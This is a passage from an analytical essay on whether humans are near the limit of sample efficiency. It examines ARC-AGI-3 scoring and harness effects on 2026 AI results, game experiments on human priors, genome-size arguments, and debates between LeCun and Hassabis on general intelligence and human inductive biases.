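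ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with 135 small games, of which ARC Prize keeps 110 private. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells her the rules or the goal. She has to work out both by playing, then use what she has learned on later, harder levels.

The score depends on how many actions she takes. Thinking is free, and only moves that affect the game count. For each level, let h be the number of actions in the human baseline and a the number the machine takes. The level score is then

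$$S = \min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. In practice ARC Prize stops a machine that has used five times the human median, to save money. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132 per cent, but the text gives the maximum as 115.)

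A game's score is an average of its level scores, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It cannot exceed 100 per cent, even if the player beats the baseline on every level. Suppose that a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each:

| Actions on every level | Game score |
|---|---|
| 40 | 25% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% |
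| 2 | 100% |

The 15 per cent allowance only lets a machine make up for a bad level with a good one. A machine that earns the maximum on the first four levels can take 23 actions on the last and still score 100 per cent.

### The human baseline

When the test launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player on each level, because one lucky early choice by a very good player could set a standard that nobody could reliably meet. The maximum score for each level rose from 100 to 115 per cent at the same time. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

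The median here covers only the people who finished the level, and many did not. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. In its data on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, 42 per cent of attempts succeeded (145 of 342). All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

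On the first version of the test, too, a panel can score much higher than its typical member if a puzzle counts as solved when any one person solves it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 76 per cent on one set of the original puzzles and 64 per cent on another. For 99 per cent of the puzzles in the second set, however, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it.

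### From half a per cent to 100

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. By November 2026 one had scored 100.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Launch prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not stated |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
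| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. GPT-6's is 99.95 per cent, far above Astra's score in the Standard set-up, so other recent entries may also come from makers' own set-ups. One new model, Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the original ARC puzzles in November but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

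A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

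ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's scores in the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses at each level of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter. Its best score in the Provider Adapter was 99.9 per cent, at a lower level, and it scored 96.7 per cent in that harness even with reasoning set to "none".

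OpenAI had already complained about the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) presented results for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra.

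The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter seems more suitable for comparing a model with a person, since a player at the testing centre did not forget her reasoning every time she pressed a key. The results also complicate Chollet's separation of memory from intelligence, because keeping more of its own thoughts changed how well the same model turned experience into skill.

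### Fewer actions than people

The score is capped at 100 per cent, so ARC Prize looked at action counts to see whether Astra had overtaken people. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even on games the machines could finish.

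*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing, but they can differ, and the test does not separate them. A player who has understood a game perfectly may still take a roundabout route to the goal, and a machine that plans better will use fewer actions without having learned anything faster.

The people also had less reason to limit their actions. ARC Prize paid them a fee for attending and 5 dollars for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions. They had about 20 minutes for each game, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Astra could do any amount of reasoning before each move, at a cost of over 300 dollars a game, compared with about 13 dollars for a human attempt.

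The test also doesn't count what Astra learned before the first game. That is reasonable for measuring how quickly an educated mind learns something new, since the human players were educated too. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much practice on similar games Astra's training included, and Chollet's 2019 formula would lower its score for that practice.

### Rivals and limits

A lead over today's machines at Atari or on the original ARC puzzles does not show how close people are to the limit of sample efficiency. In 2015, DQN needed hundreds of times as much data as people did to learn Atari games, but by 2021 a different program had closed that gap on the median game.

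Cases where people lose to a machine are more informative. If a machine with no better starting knowledge reaches the same skill from half the samples, people need at least twice the minimum number of samples. EfficientZero V2 clearly started with less knowledge than the games tester, though its quick reactions account for some of its wins. Astra's advantage in the number of actions is harder to interpret because its starting knowledge is unknown.

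A defender of Chollet can also object that his claim was about smart individuals, while ARC Prize compares Astra with the median player who finished each level. The best first-time players used fewer actions than the median player. Comparing Astra with them would test his claim better, and this is possible for the public set because ARC Prize has published step-by-step records of the human games in it.

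The headline score doesn't help answer this question because, as momom2 correctly complained in *momom2's Shortform*, the scoring can't measure performance above human level. GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, and would have done so whether it needed as many actions as the median player, half as many or a tenth. The scores of successive models would level off at 100 because ARC Prize chose that ceiling, though someone who plotted them might take it for a natural limit on learning.

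For each game, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions that a player who already knows the rules and goal would need to finish. A first-time player needs more because she has to explore. Chollet's claim depends on how many extra actions the best possible learner would need.

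## Where does human sample efficiency come from?

People learn new tasks quickly partly because they start with a lot of useful knowledge and partly because they are good at learning. In experiments with video games, people do much worse when they cannot use that knowledge. Researchers still disagree about how much of people's speed comes from the way they learn.

### A game without clues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play an unfamiliar game. The player has to move a character across platforms and up ladders to fetch a key and reach a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers asked players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal.

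They then changed how the game looked or worked, while keeping the same layout and the same shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version:

| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
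| Dangerous things look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, and decoy blocks surround them | 7.7 | 20.2 |

The plain blocks hide what things mean. Nearly everyone who played the original went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 people who saw blocks did so. The disguised empty space hides *affordances*, the actions that a thing seems to allow, such as standing on a ledge. The last two versions each add a second mask to an earlier one. Decoys stop players from relying on the idea that anything that stands out is worth investigating, which raised the time from 4.3 minutes to 7.7. Making every platform look different stops them from assuming that similar things behave similarly, which raised the time from 4.7 minutes to 7.6.

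People also took about 3 minutes when the researchers turned the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, or when they reversed the arrow keys.

In the hardest version, the researchers hid meanings, objects, affordances and similarities together. The average time rose to about 20 minutes, eleven times that of the original game, and players died about 40 times each. Many gave up, so the researchers raised the payment from 1 dollar to 2.25 to keep people playing. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average probably understates the difficulty, because players who gave up had no finishing time and the time limit was 30 minutes.

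Even these players kept some of their usual knowledge, such as that things fall downwards and that the left arrow moves the character left. They also knew that a game has a goal and that the character would not vanish while they looked away. The researchers built a harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish it even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

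To check whether the masked versions were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a game-playing program with no knowledge of keys or ladders on smaller versions of the game. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to its performance. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network was built to treat similar patches of a picture in similar ways. People were therefore slower on the masked versions mostly because they could no longer use their priors.

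When all ladders look the same, a player who climbs one learns something about all of them. An ideal learner with human priors would also need longer without that clue, so the results do not show that people learned badly from the evidence that remained.

People also remained far more sample-efficient than the program when the game was made harder for them to interpret. In a simple game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million actions, or 1,300 times as many. After the researchers hid meanings and affordances, people needed 6,500 key presses and the program still needed about 4 million actions, or about 600 times as many. People's remaining advantage could come from the priors they still had, from a better way of learning, or from both.

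### Giving a machine human assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues ran the opposite experiment by giving a program some of the assumptions that people bring to games. The program learned new games about as fast as people do.

The program, called EMPA, assumes that the world consists of objects of various types. An object may stay still, drift, wander at random, or chase or avoid another object. Objects affect each other only when they touch, and only in a few ways, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other. A player wins or loses when no objects of some type are left.

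These assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules for a game with ten types of object. Identifying one of them takes about 125 bits, or the answers to 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. EMPA starts by treating all the sets as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its initial knowledge of how games work therefore comes from the limits on which sets of rules it considers.

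EMPA also uses its assumptions to decide what to do. If the character has never touched a blue block, EMPA plans a route to one to find out what happens. Once it has a theory of the game, it simulates the results of different moves and searches for a sequence that wins, breaking the problem into smaller goals, such as reaching a key.

The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. The games came from 27 basic designs and their variants, and each had four to six levels. People and programs both saw plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. The researchers measured efficiency as

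$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{actions taken}}$$

In 1,000 actions, someone who wins all five levels scores 0.005, while someone who wins only two scores 0.0008, about a sixth as much.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people in roughly two thirds of them. The researchers also tested Double DQN, a variant of the program that learned Atari games in 2015. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In a game where players push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 actions. Double DQN took 250,000 actions to win two levels and had not won a third after a million.

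The result is strong evidence that the right assumptions can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. But EMPA's assumptions fit these games unusually well, because its theories are written in part of the language that programmers used to create the games. A person has to consider many rules that this language cannot express. EMPA also receives a list of objects and their positions, while people have to find the objects on the screen (though this is easy when the objects are coloured blocks). Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that match the program's assumptions less closely.

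Besides knowing which rules are possible, EMPA needs a good way to find out which are true and to act on them. When the researchers kept its theories but replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves, it failed badly in games where the player must do several things in order before learning how to win. Removing parts of the planner caused similar failures.

### Can a genome hold the priors?

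If people begin with such useful assumptions, evolution is an obvious possible source. A common objection is that the human genome is too small to contain much knowledge.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms, which requires 2 bits, so the genome contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size at one byte per pair.) A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times as much. Patel argues that evolution cannot have trained people the way developers pre-train a language model, because the genome is too small to hold the trained parameters.

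The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador (2019) estimates in *A critique of pure learning* that the brain has 100 billion nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each. Specifying where one connection leads takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. This limit does not apply to very simple animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, and a list of them would fit in about 7 kilobytes.

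Zador proposes that the genome of a large animal contains rules for wiring a brain. A short rule can produce a huge network. For instance, "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, although a brain wired only by that rule could not do much.

Wiring rules can still produce quite specific behaviour. Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows and others dig simple ones. If a mother of one species raises the young of another, the young still dig like their biological parents. In other cases the genome supplies a framework that experience fills in. The first time a young rat explores outside the nest, it forms cells that respond to particular places, but the place each cell responds to depends on where the rat goes. Zador suggests that face recognition and perhaps language work similarly in people.

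Zador argues that the genome's limited space may even help. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes experiments with a "genome" much smaller than the artificial network it had to specify. The restriction favoured simple wiring patterns that the network could reuse and adapt when its environment changed. A genome with room for every detail could store solutions that work only in particular circumstances.

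The size argument is also weaker if we compare the genome with the data a person receives. At 4 bits a word, the 200 million words that a person meets by the age of 18 contain about 100 megabytes. The genome could hold more than seven times that. Much of it has nothing to do with the brain, but even a tenth would hold 75 megabytes. A useful prior can also be tiny. "Things that look alike behave alike" fits into a few dozen characters, and Dubey's players took almost three minutes longer when they couldn't use it.

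The genome is too small for people to be born with anything like a trained model's store of facts, but it has plenty of room for general assumptions that save a learner a lot of data. Evolution could have collected those assumptions from the lives of what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals", provided that some useful bias existed for selection to work on, as the meta-theorem on evolution requires.

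It is less clear how much this explains about people. A spider can hunt from birth and a colt can walk within hours, but Zador accepts that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

### Rewards that guide learning

A genome could also improve learning by determining what the learner wants. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, defended this idea in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Developers usually train AI systems with one simple objective, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific objectives, which apply to different regions at different ages and together act as a curriculum.

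His account draws on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two parts. A *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. An older *steering subsystem* contains inborn reactions and rewards. For example, it may make a person flinch when something small and dark runs towards her. The learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch. Because it can use everything she knows, it also learns to react to the word "spider", or to a room where she once saw one, even though evolution could not have built in a reaction to either.

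This would take up very little of the genome. Patel suggests that the brain might need a thousand rewards, each of which might take one line of computer code. At 50 characters a line, this comes to 50 kilobytes, less than 0.01 per cent of the genome. Marblestone adds that only a small number of genes distinguish people from chimpanzees, so whatever makes people better learners must also have a short description.

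The biological evidence is indirect. Researchers who catalogued cells in the mouse brain found many more unusual types in the regions that Marblestone assigns to steering than in the cortex. He argues that inborn circuits need distinctive cells to connect correctly, while the cortex repeats a few standard types. The finding fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the brain has a varied set of rewards. Marblestone presents the idea as a hunch.

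There is better evidence that a short reward can reduce the data a learner needs. In the small version of their platform game, Dubey and colleagues found that a standard program was still far from finishing after 10 million steps, because it received no reward until it reached the end. A program with an added reward for curiosity finished in about 4 million steps.

*The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a 2026 blog post about human learning, argues that rewards show a learner what matters but don't give her an understanding of it. A child who burns her hand on a stove has a reason to avoid stoves, but she needs to work out that heat caused the pain to be careful with irons and candles too. The post also warns that if curiosity, imitation and shame all count as rewards, calling something a reward no longer explains anything. This seems right as a criticism of theories that attribute everything to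 rewards. But rewards could still make learning much more efficient by directing a child's attention to useful information, such as what her parents are looking at when they speak.

### Experience from earlier tasks

People also acquire priors during their lives. A child who can recognise other dogs after seeing one has already spent years learning about animals, faces and movement. *The Trap of the Three Buckets* compares the child with a physicist who solves a problem at a glance after decades of practice.

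Dubey and colleagues compared their results with research on infants and found that the priors that appear first were also the ones whose loss slowed players most. Babies seem to have some notion of separate objects by two months, and they group things by similarity at three to five months. They become good at recognising particular objects, and at telling a safe step from a cliff, only at around 18 months or later. The pattern is suggestive, but with only four priors, two of which appear at about the same age, the orders would match by chance about one time in twelve.

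Children also gather better data than a passive learner would. A baby who drops a spoon again and again is testing what falls, what makes a noise and what her parents will do. Choosing one's own tests can greatly reduce the data needed, as it did with the noisy panel of 120 switches. But a child has to know which tests are worth trying, which again depends on her priors.

### What other people hand on

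Through culture, people learn the results of experiments they never performed. Patel mentions the anthropologist Joe Henrich's example of a bean that is poisonous unless the cook prepares it in about ten exact steps. If each of ten steps is a choice between two options, and any mistake leaves the bean poisonous, there are 1,024 possible recipes. Someone working alone would need about 500 attempts on average to find the right one, and each failed attempt could poison her. A child can learn the recipe from her grandmother without any trial and error.

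The recipe contains only ten bits of information, but discovering it would take hundreds of dangerous samples. Schooling saves data in the same way. A pupil can learn Galileo's law of falling bodies in one lesson. She is also taught a notation for numbers, words for useful categories, and methods such as long division, all of which took many people a long time to develop.

Tsividis and colleagues note that people learn video games more efficiently by watching an experienced player or reading the instructions than by playing on their own. A comparison that counts only the learner's own attempts therefore credits her with work that others did.

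But culture alone cannot explain why people need less language than machines, because a model trained on trillions of words also receives the recipes, the laws of physics and the methods of arithmetic, usually in many versions. A pupil may benefit from a teacher who notices her misunderstandings, but simply putting easier text first did little for the models in the BabyLM Challenge. People must also extract more from what they are told, either because they understand the world it describes or because they have a better way of learning.

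### Priors or a better algorithm?

Those who think priors explain most of the gap can point to both game experiments. People learned much more slowly when they could not use their priors, and a program with similar priors learned as fast as people did, using Bayes' rule and planning methods that researchers already understood. On this view, human learning looks superior mostly because researchers compare an experienced person with a machine that starts from nothing.

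Byrnes thinks the brain also has a much better learning algorithm than any current AI system. He argues that no known algorithm could learn to drive the way a teenager does, and he points to the brain's ability to keep learning throughout life and to plan using its own model of the world. Marblestone's account of rewards relies on Byrnes's theory, but Byrnes himself puts more weight on the learning algorithm than on the rewards.

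The size of the genome supports his case. If a newborn's brain contains few facts, a person must learn nearly everything she knows about cars, grammar and other people within her lifetime. Her knowledge at 16 is a prior for driving, but she also had to learn it, and she did so from far less language than a model receives. Calling it a prior therefore does not explain how she learned it so efficiently.

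EMPA doesn't settle the matter either. It is not a neural network, so its success does not show that today's usual training methods would match people if they started with human priors. The available results suggest that priors and method both matter:

| Starting assumptions | Simple exploration | Deliberate exploration or planning |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Double DQN was over 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of 90 games | EfficientZero V2 beat a human tester in 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours' play |
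| Human-like | EMPA with random exploration failed in many games that need a sequence of steps | EMPA was within a factor of ten of people in 79 of 90 games |

The Atari games differ from the other 90, so the table does not allow an exact comparison. But it counts against any explanation that relies on priors alone or method alone.

It may not be possible to divide the credit between priors and the learning algorithm. Suppose a machine needs 1,000,000 samples to learn a task. Human priors alone would reduce this to 100,000, a better algorithm alone to 50,000, and both together to 1,000. If we add the priors first, they reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10, and the algorithm then reduces it by a factor of 100. If we add the algorithm first, it reduces the number by a factor of 20, and the priors then reduce it by a factor of 50. Both calculations are correct, but they give the priors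 very different shares of the credit.

The dispute is partly about words, because learning algorithms have inductive biases, and one that suits the real world well could count as a prior that evolution supplied. It is more useful to ask how far the human advantage extends. If it comes mainly from assumptions about objects, gravity and other people, people should lose most of their lead on tasks where those assumptions don't help, whereas they should keep it if they have a better general method of learning. The fully masked game was a step towards such a test, but it was too hard for the programs of 2018. Researchers could now give the game to people and to a current program with the same playing time.

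### Efficiency as a good fit

If human sample efficiency comes mostly from priors, it largely measures how well people's assumptions suit the tasks we give them. A machine with the same assumptions and a reasonable learning method could then match people on those tasks. EMPA nearly always came within a factor of ten of human sample efficiency. The machine would need the same number of samples for the next game whether its designers wrote the assumptions in or it learned them from other data. Chollet's 2019 formula would lower the machine's score for this built-in knowledge, but it would have to do the same for people.

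A machine could also have assumptions that suit a task better than people's do. EMPA was more efficient than people in most of the games, partly because it moved faster than most of them and accounted for every available action. It also started with more precise assumptions about what kinds of rules to expect. The result is therefore compatible with people learning almost as well as their own priors allow.

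Strong priors can also do harm. Dubey and colleagues made another small game in which a robot could walk to a princess, but the empty space around them contained hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

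## Are human inductive biases general or fitted to a niche?

Human inductive biases work well on many problems that played no part in human evolution, but they make some simple patterns hard to learn. A learner's *niche* is the range of problems that its inductive bias fits, whether through evolution, upbringing or design. People had disagreed for years about how narrow the human niche is, and the argument resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only imagine they have it.

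Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense means doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it will meet. But he considers the brain an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so he thinks it could in principle learn any computable task.

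That argument is about what people can eventually learn, while Chollet's claim is about how much data they need. But a person with pencil and paper can reduce the data they need by carrying out a learning algorithm by hand. For example, few people could tell which of the 120 switches matter by looking at examples, but someone who knows Gaussian elimination could work it out from 130 examples if the lamp never gives a wrong reading. The 1.7 million steps would take her about 20 days, working nonstop at one step a second. She would also be relying on a method that people took a long time to invent.

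LeCun's favourite example of human weakness is chess. In an interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that a 30-dollar gadget can beat most people at it. Hassabis finds it more impressive that people invented chess, along with science and airliners, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. LeCun attributes the weakness to people lacking the speed and memory to explore possible moves. Chollet does not count speed and memory as intelligence, but they still affect how much data people need. A program can become a superhuman chess player by practising against itself, given only the rules, while a person learns a great deal from other people's games.

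### Counting visual tasks

LeCun had already made his case with numbers in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A visual task such as "is there a cat?" assigns a yes or a no to every pattern, so the number of possible tasks is

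$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

In the interview, LeCun drops an exponent and gives the number of patterns as the number of tasks. He says the visual cortex can compute only a tiny sliver of these tasks. A generous estimate supports him. At 32 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, describing a brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. So there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, which between them can perform almost none of the possible tasks.

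The count is correct, but the same limit applies to every physical learner. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could still represent only a negligible share of these tasks, so the count does not show that people are more specialised than any other mind.

Nearly all the tasks are also patternless, so the answers a learner has seen don't help it predict the rest. Failing at such tasks doesn't put people at a disadvantage, because no other learner could do better.

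*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, makes a similar argument, that people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated computer program chosen at random will do. One commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict it either.

LeCun accepts that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. He also tells Manyika that, according to the no-free-lunch theorems, any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. "A small *share* of tasks" would be more accurate. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no cases remain unseen. Any given learner will get 60 per cent or more of them right on only about one in seven billion of the possible functions. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, so it will do that well on about 10²⁹¹ of them, which could include every task that anyone will ever care about.

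LeCun's more interesting example is heat, where physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature and ignore the position and velocity of each molecule. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so this description leaves out almost all the information. LeCun suggests that the molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that people are not wired to perceive. A learnable pattern that people miss would be good evidence for his view, but he doesn't identify one. The motion could also resemble the output of a secure pseudorandom generator, whose pattern no fast learner can find.

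### A scrambled optic nerve

In the same interview, LeCun imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the million fibres in a fixed, random way. He says even someone who had this done in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people. Cells in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, but after the shuffle, signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart.

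This thought experiment is better evidence than the count because the shuffled signal contains exactly as much information as the original. Nobody has tried it on a person, but the prediction is plausible. A learner without a built-in layout could cope much better. Neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so it could work out which fibres carry neighbouring points from how often their signals agree. Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tested this idea on shuffled pictures in 2007 and found that about a thousand pictures were enough to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand pixels.

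Animal experiments show that the brain is flexible in some ways. In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets later responded to lights as things they saw rather than heard. But the new connections kept some of their spatial order, so this change was much easier to adapt to than LeCun's shuffle.

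The bias towards neighbouring points helps people see trees and faces, because light from neighbouring parts of an object lands on neighbouring parts of the retina. But it doesn't help them read a table of the activity of a thousand genes, where the order of the columns is arbitrary. Scientists often turn such tables into charts, partly so that they can find patterns by eye.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

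LeCun and three co-authors developed his position into a proposal for AI research in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They want researchers to aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* instead of "general" intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence can learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They propose measuring it by how fast the system acquires new skills.

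Goldfeder and colleagues consider this definition close to Chollet's, but they object to the word "general" and to his use of human performance as the benchmark. If "fast" means learning from few examples, their goal also conflicts with his 2026 claim, because a machine can learn much faster than people only if people are well short of the limit. If it means learning in few hours, there is no conflict, because a machine could need as many examples as a person but process them a thousand times faster. Goldfeder and colleagues do not measure how close people are to the limit in either sense.

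Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will outperform generalists. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so they conclude that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. They present this as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorems, but those theorems do not involve energy. The argument is also strongest if each task needs separate effort. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete for capacity.

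Whether specialising is worthwhile depends on how much effort each ability takes to build. In the 2014 forum post's example, minds have separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and a mind's power is the product of its scores. Scores of 10, 10 and 10 give a power of 1,000, while scores of 100, 5 and 5 give 2,500. If both minds are equally hard to build, the specialist is the better choice. But if effort is proportional to the total of the scores, the specialist takes 110 units of effort. With the same effort, a balanced mind could score about 37 on each ability and have a power of about 49,000.

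### Six ways to sort eight figures

A better test of human biases is to look for simple, learnable patterns that people learn slowly. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a classic experiment of this kind. They used eight figures that differed in three features, such as shape, colour and size, and divided them into two groups of four. Participants saw one figure at a time, guessed its group and heard the right answer, repeating this until they stopped making mistakes.

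There are 70 ways to make the division, but only six types if we ignore which feature plays which part:

| Type | Example of a group | Number of ways | Length of shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black figures | 6 | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 6 | 4 |
| III | Large black figures and small triangles | 24 | 4 |
| IV | Figures with at least two of: black, triangular, large | 8 | 5 |
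| V | Black figures, but with the large white triangle in place of the large black one | 24 | 6 |
| VI | Figures with exactly one or all three of: black, triangular, large | 2 | 10 |

The last column counts how many times the shortest rule mentions a feature, if the rule may use only "and", "or" and "not".

A learner that considered all 70 divisions equally likely would find every type equally hard, because its guesses would depend only on how many figures of each group it had already seen. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and they found type VI hardest. Jacob Feldman extended the experiment to 41 types of rule in 2000 and found that difficulty was roughly proportional to the length of the shortest rule. (Ronaldo Vigo later shortened some of Feldman's rules, and the table uses the shorter versions. They no longer explain why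 people find type II easier than type III.)

So people do prefer simple rules, but how simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Type VI, the rule for the lamp with three switches, is very short if the vocabulary includes "an odd number of". A learner that considered only odd-or-even rules could identify it from four suitable figures, while most people have to memorise all eight. With ten features, that learner would need 11 suitable figures, and someone memorising every figure would need 1,024.

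The order of difficulty also depends on the species. J. David Smith and colleagues gave the same six types to rhesus monkeys in 2004 and found that type II was particularly hard for them, although people learn it quickly.

Odd-or-even rules are clear evidence that human biases are poorly suited to some regular patterns. They are weaker evidence that this is much of a disadvantage, because such rules are rare outside engineering, where computers use them to check data for errors.

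### Straight lines and rapid growth

People also expect one quantity to rise steadily with another. In a typical experiment, a person sees a bar of a certain length, guesses the length of a second bar and then sees the right answer. Berndt Brehmer found in the 1970s that people first try an increasing straight line, then a decreasing one, then curves.

Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky measured this bias in 2007 by arranging learners in chains of nine. The first person in each chain learned from data the researchers supplied, and each later person learned from the previous person's answers. Some chains began with an increasing line and others with a decreasing line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Most chains ended with an increasing line, whatever they had started with.

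Suppose each learner follows Bayes' rule and gives each possible answer with the probability she assigns to it. Her prior then influences the answers she passes on, while the effect of the original data fades with every step, so in a long enough chain the answers depend only on the prior. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people start with a strong preference for increasing straight lines.

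This preference is usually helpful, because many relationships are close to straight over a short range. But it leads to large errors when something grows by a constant percentage. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. Most people gave less than a tenth of that. A straight line through the last two values gives only 613.

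This is a better example of a harmful bias than type VI, because the five numbers were enough to find the pattern, and epidemics and debts can grow in the same way. But anyone who has learned to divide each number by the one before it can avoid the mistake. The bias affects which patterns people notice unaided, and education can change that.

### Invented grammars

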